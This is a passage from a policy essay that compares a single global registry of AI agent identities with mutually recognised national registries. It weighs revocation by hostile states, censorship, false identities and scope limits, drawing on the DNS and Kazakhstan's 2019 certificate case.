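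Without a central list, every pair of countries would need its own agreement, which for 190 countries means 17,955 agreements (190 × 189 ÷ 2). The countries would soon want a common list of national registries, and whoever kept it would control a new root. A government at war could then ask for its enemy's registry to be removed. Deleting that one entry would cut off all 40,000 agents, just as deleting .ru would have cut off the domains under it.

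| | One global registry | National registries that recognise each other |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile state asks for mass revocation | One organisation decides | Each country decides for itself |
| A government wants to silence a critic's agent | It must persuade the registry or its host country | It can order its own registry, and others may copy the result |
| A registry issues false identities | Every user is at risk | The damage stays in one country if others limit what each registry can certify |
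| A company trades in many countries | It registers once | It registers once if recognition holds, or again wherever it fails |

National registries would need limits on what they can vouch for. The structure of the DNS lets the registry for .ru change names under .ru but not under .de. Certificates have no such limit unless the services that check them add one. In 2019 Kazakhstan told people to install a government certificate that would have let it read their encrypted traffic, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it in their browsers. Services should therefore accept a national agent registry only for agents from that country.

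Owners also need to be able to leave their own country's registry. The exiled newspaper can move to .com, and an agent that helps its readers should be able to register abroad too. Some governments would refuse to recognise such agents, but services elsewhere could still accept them. Those services should also check the reason for a revocation before they apply it themselves, since under rules like Russia's draft a national registry might have only three hours to obey an order.
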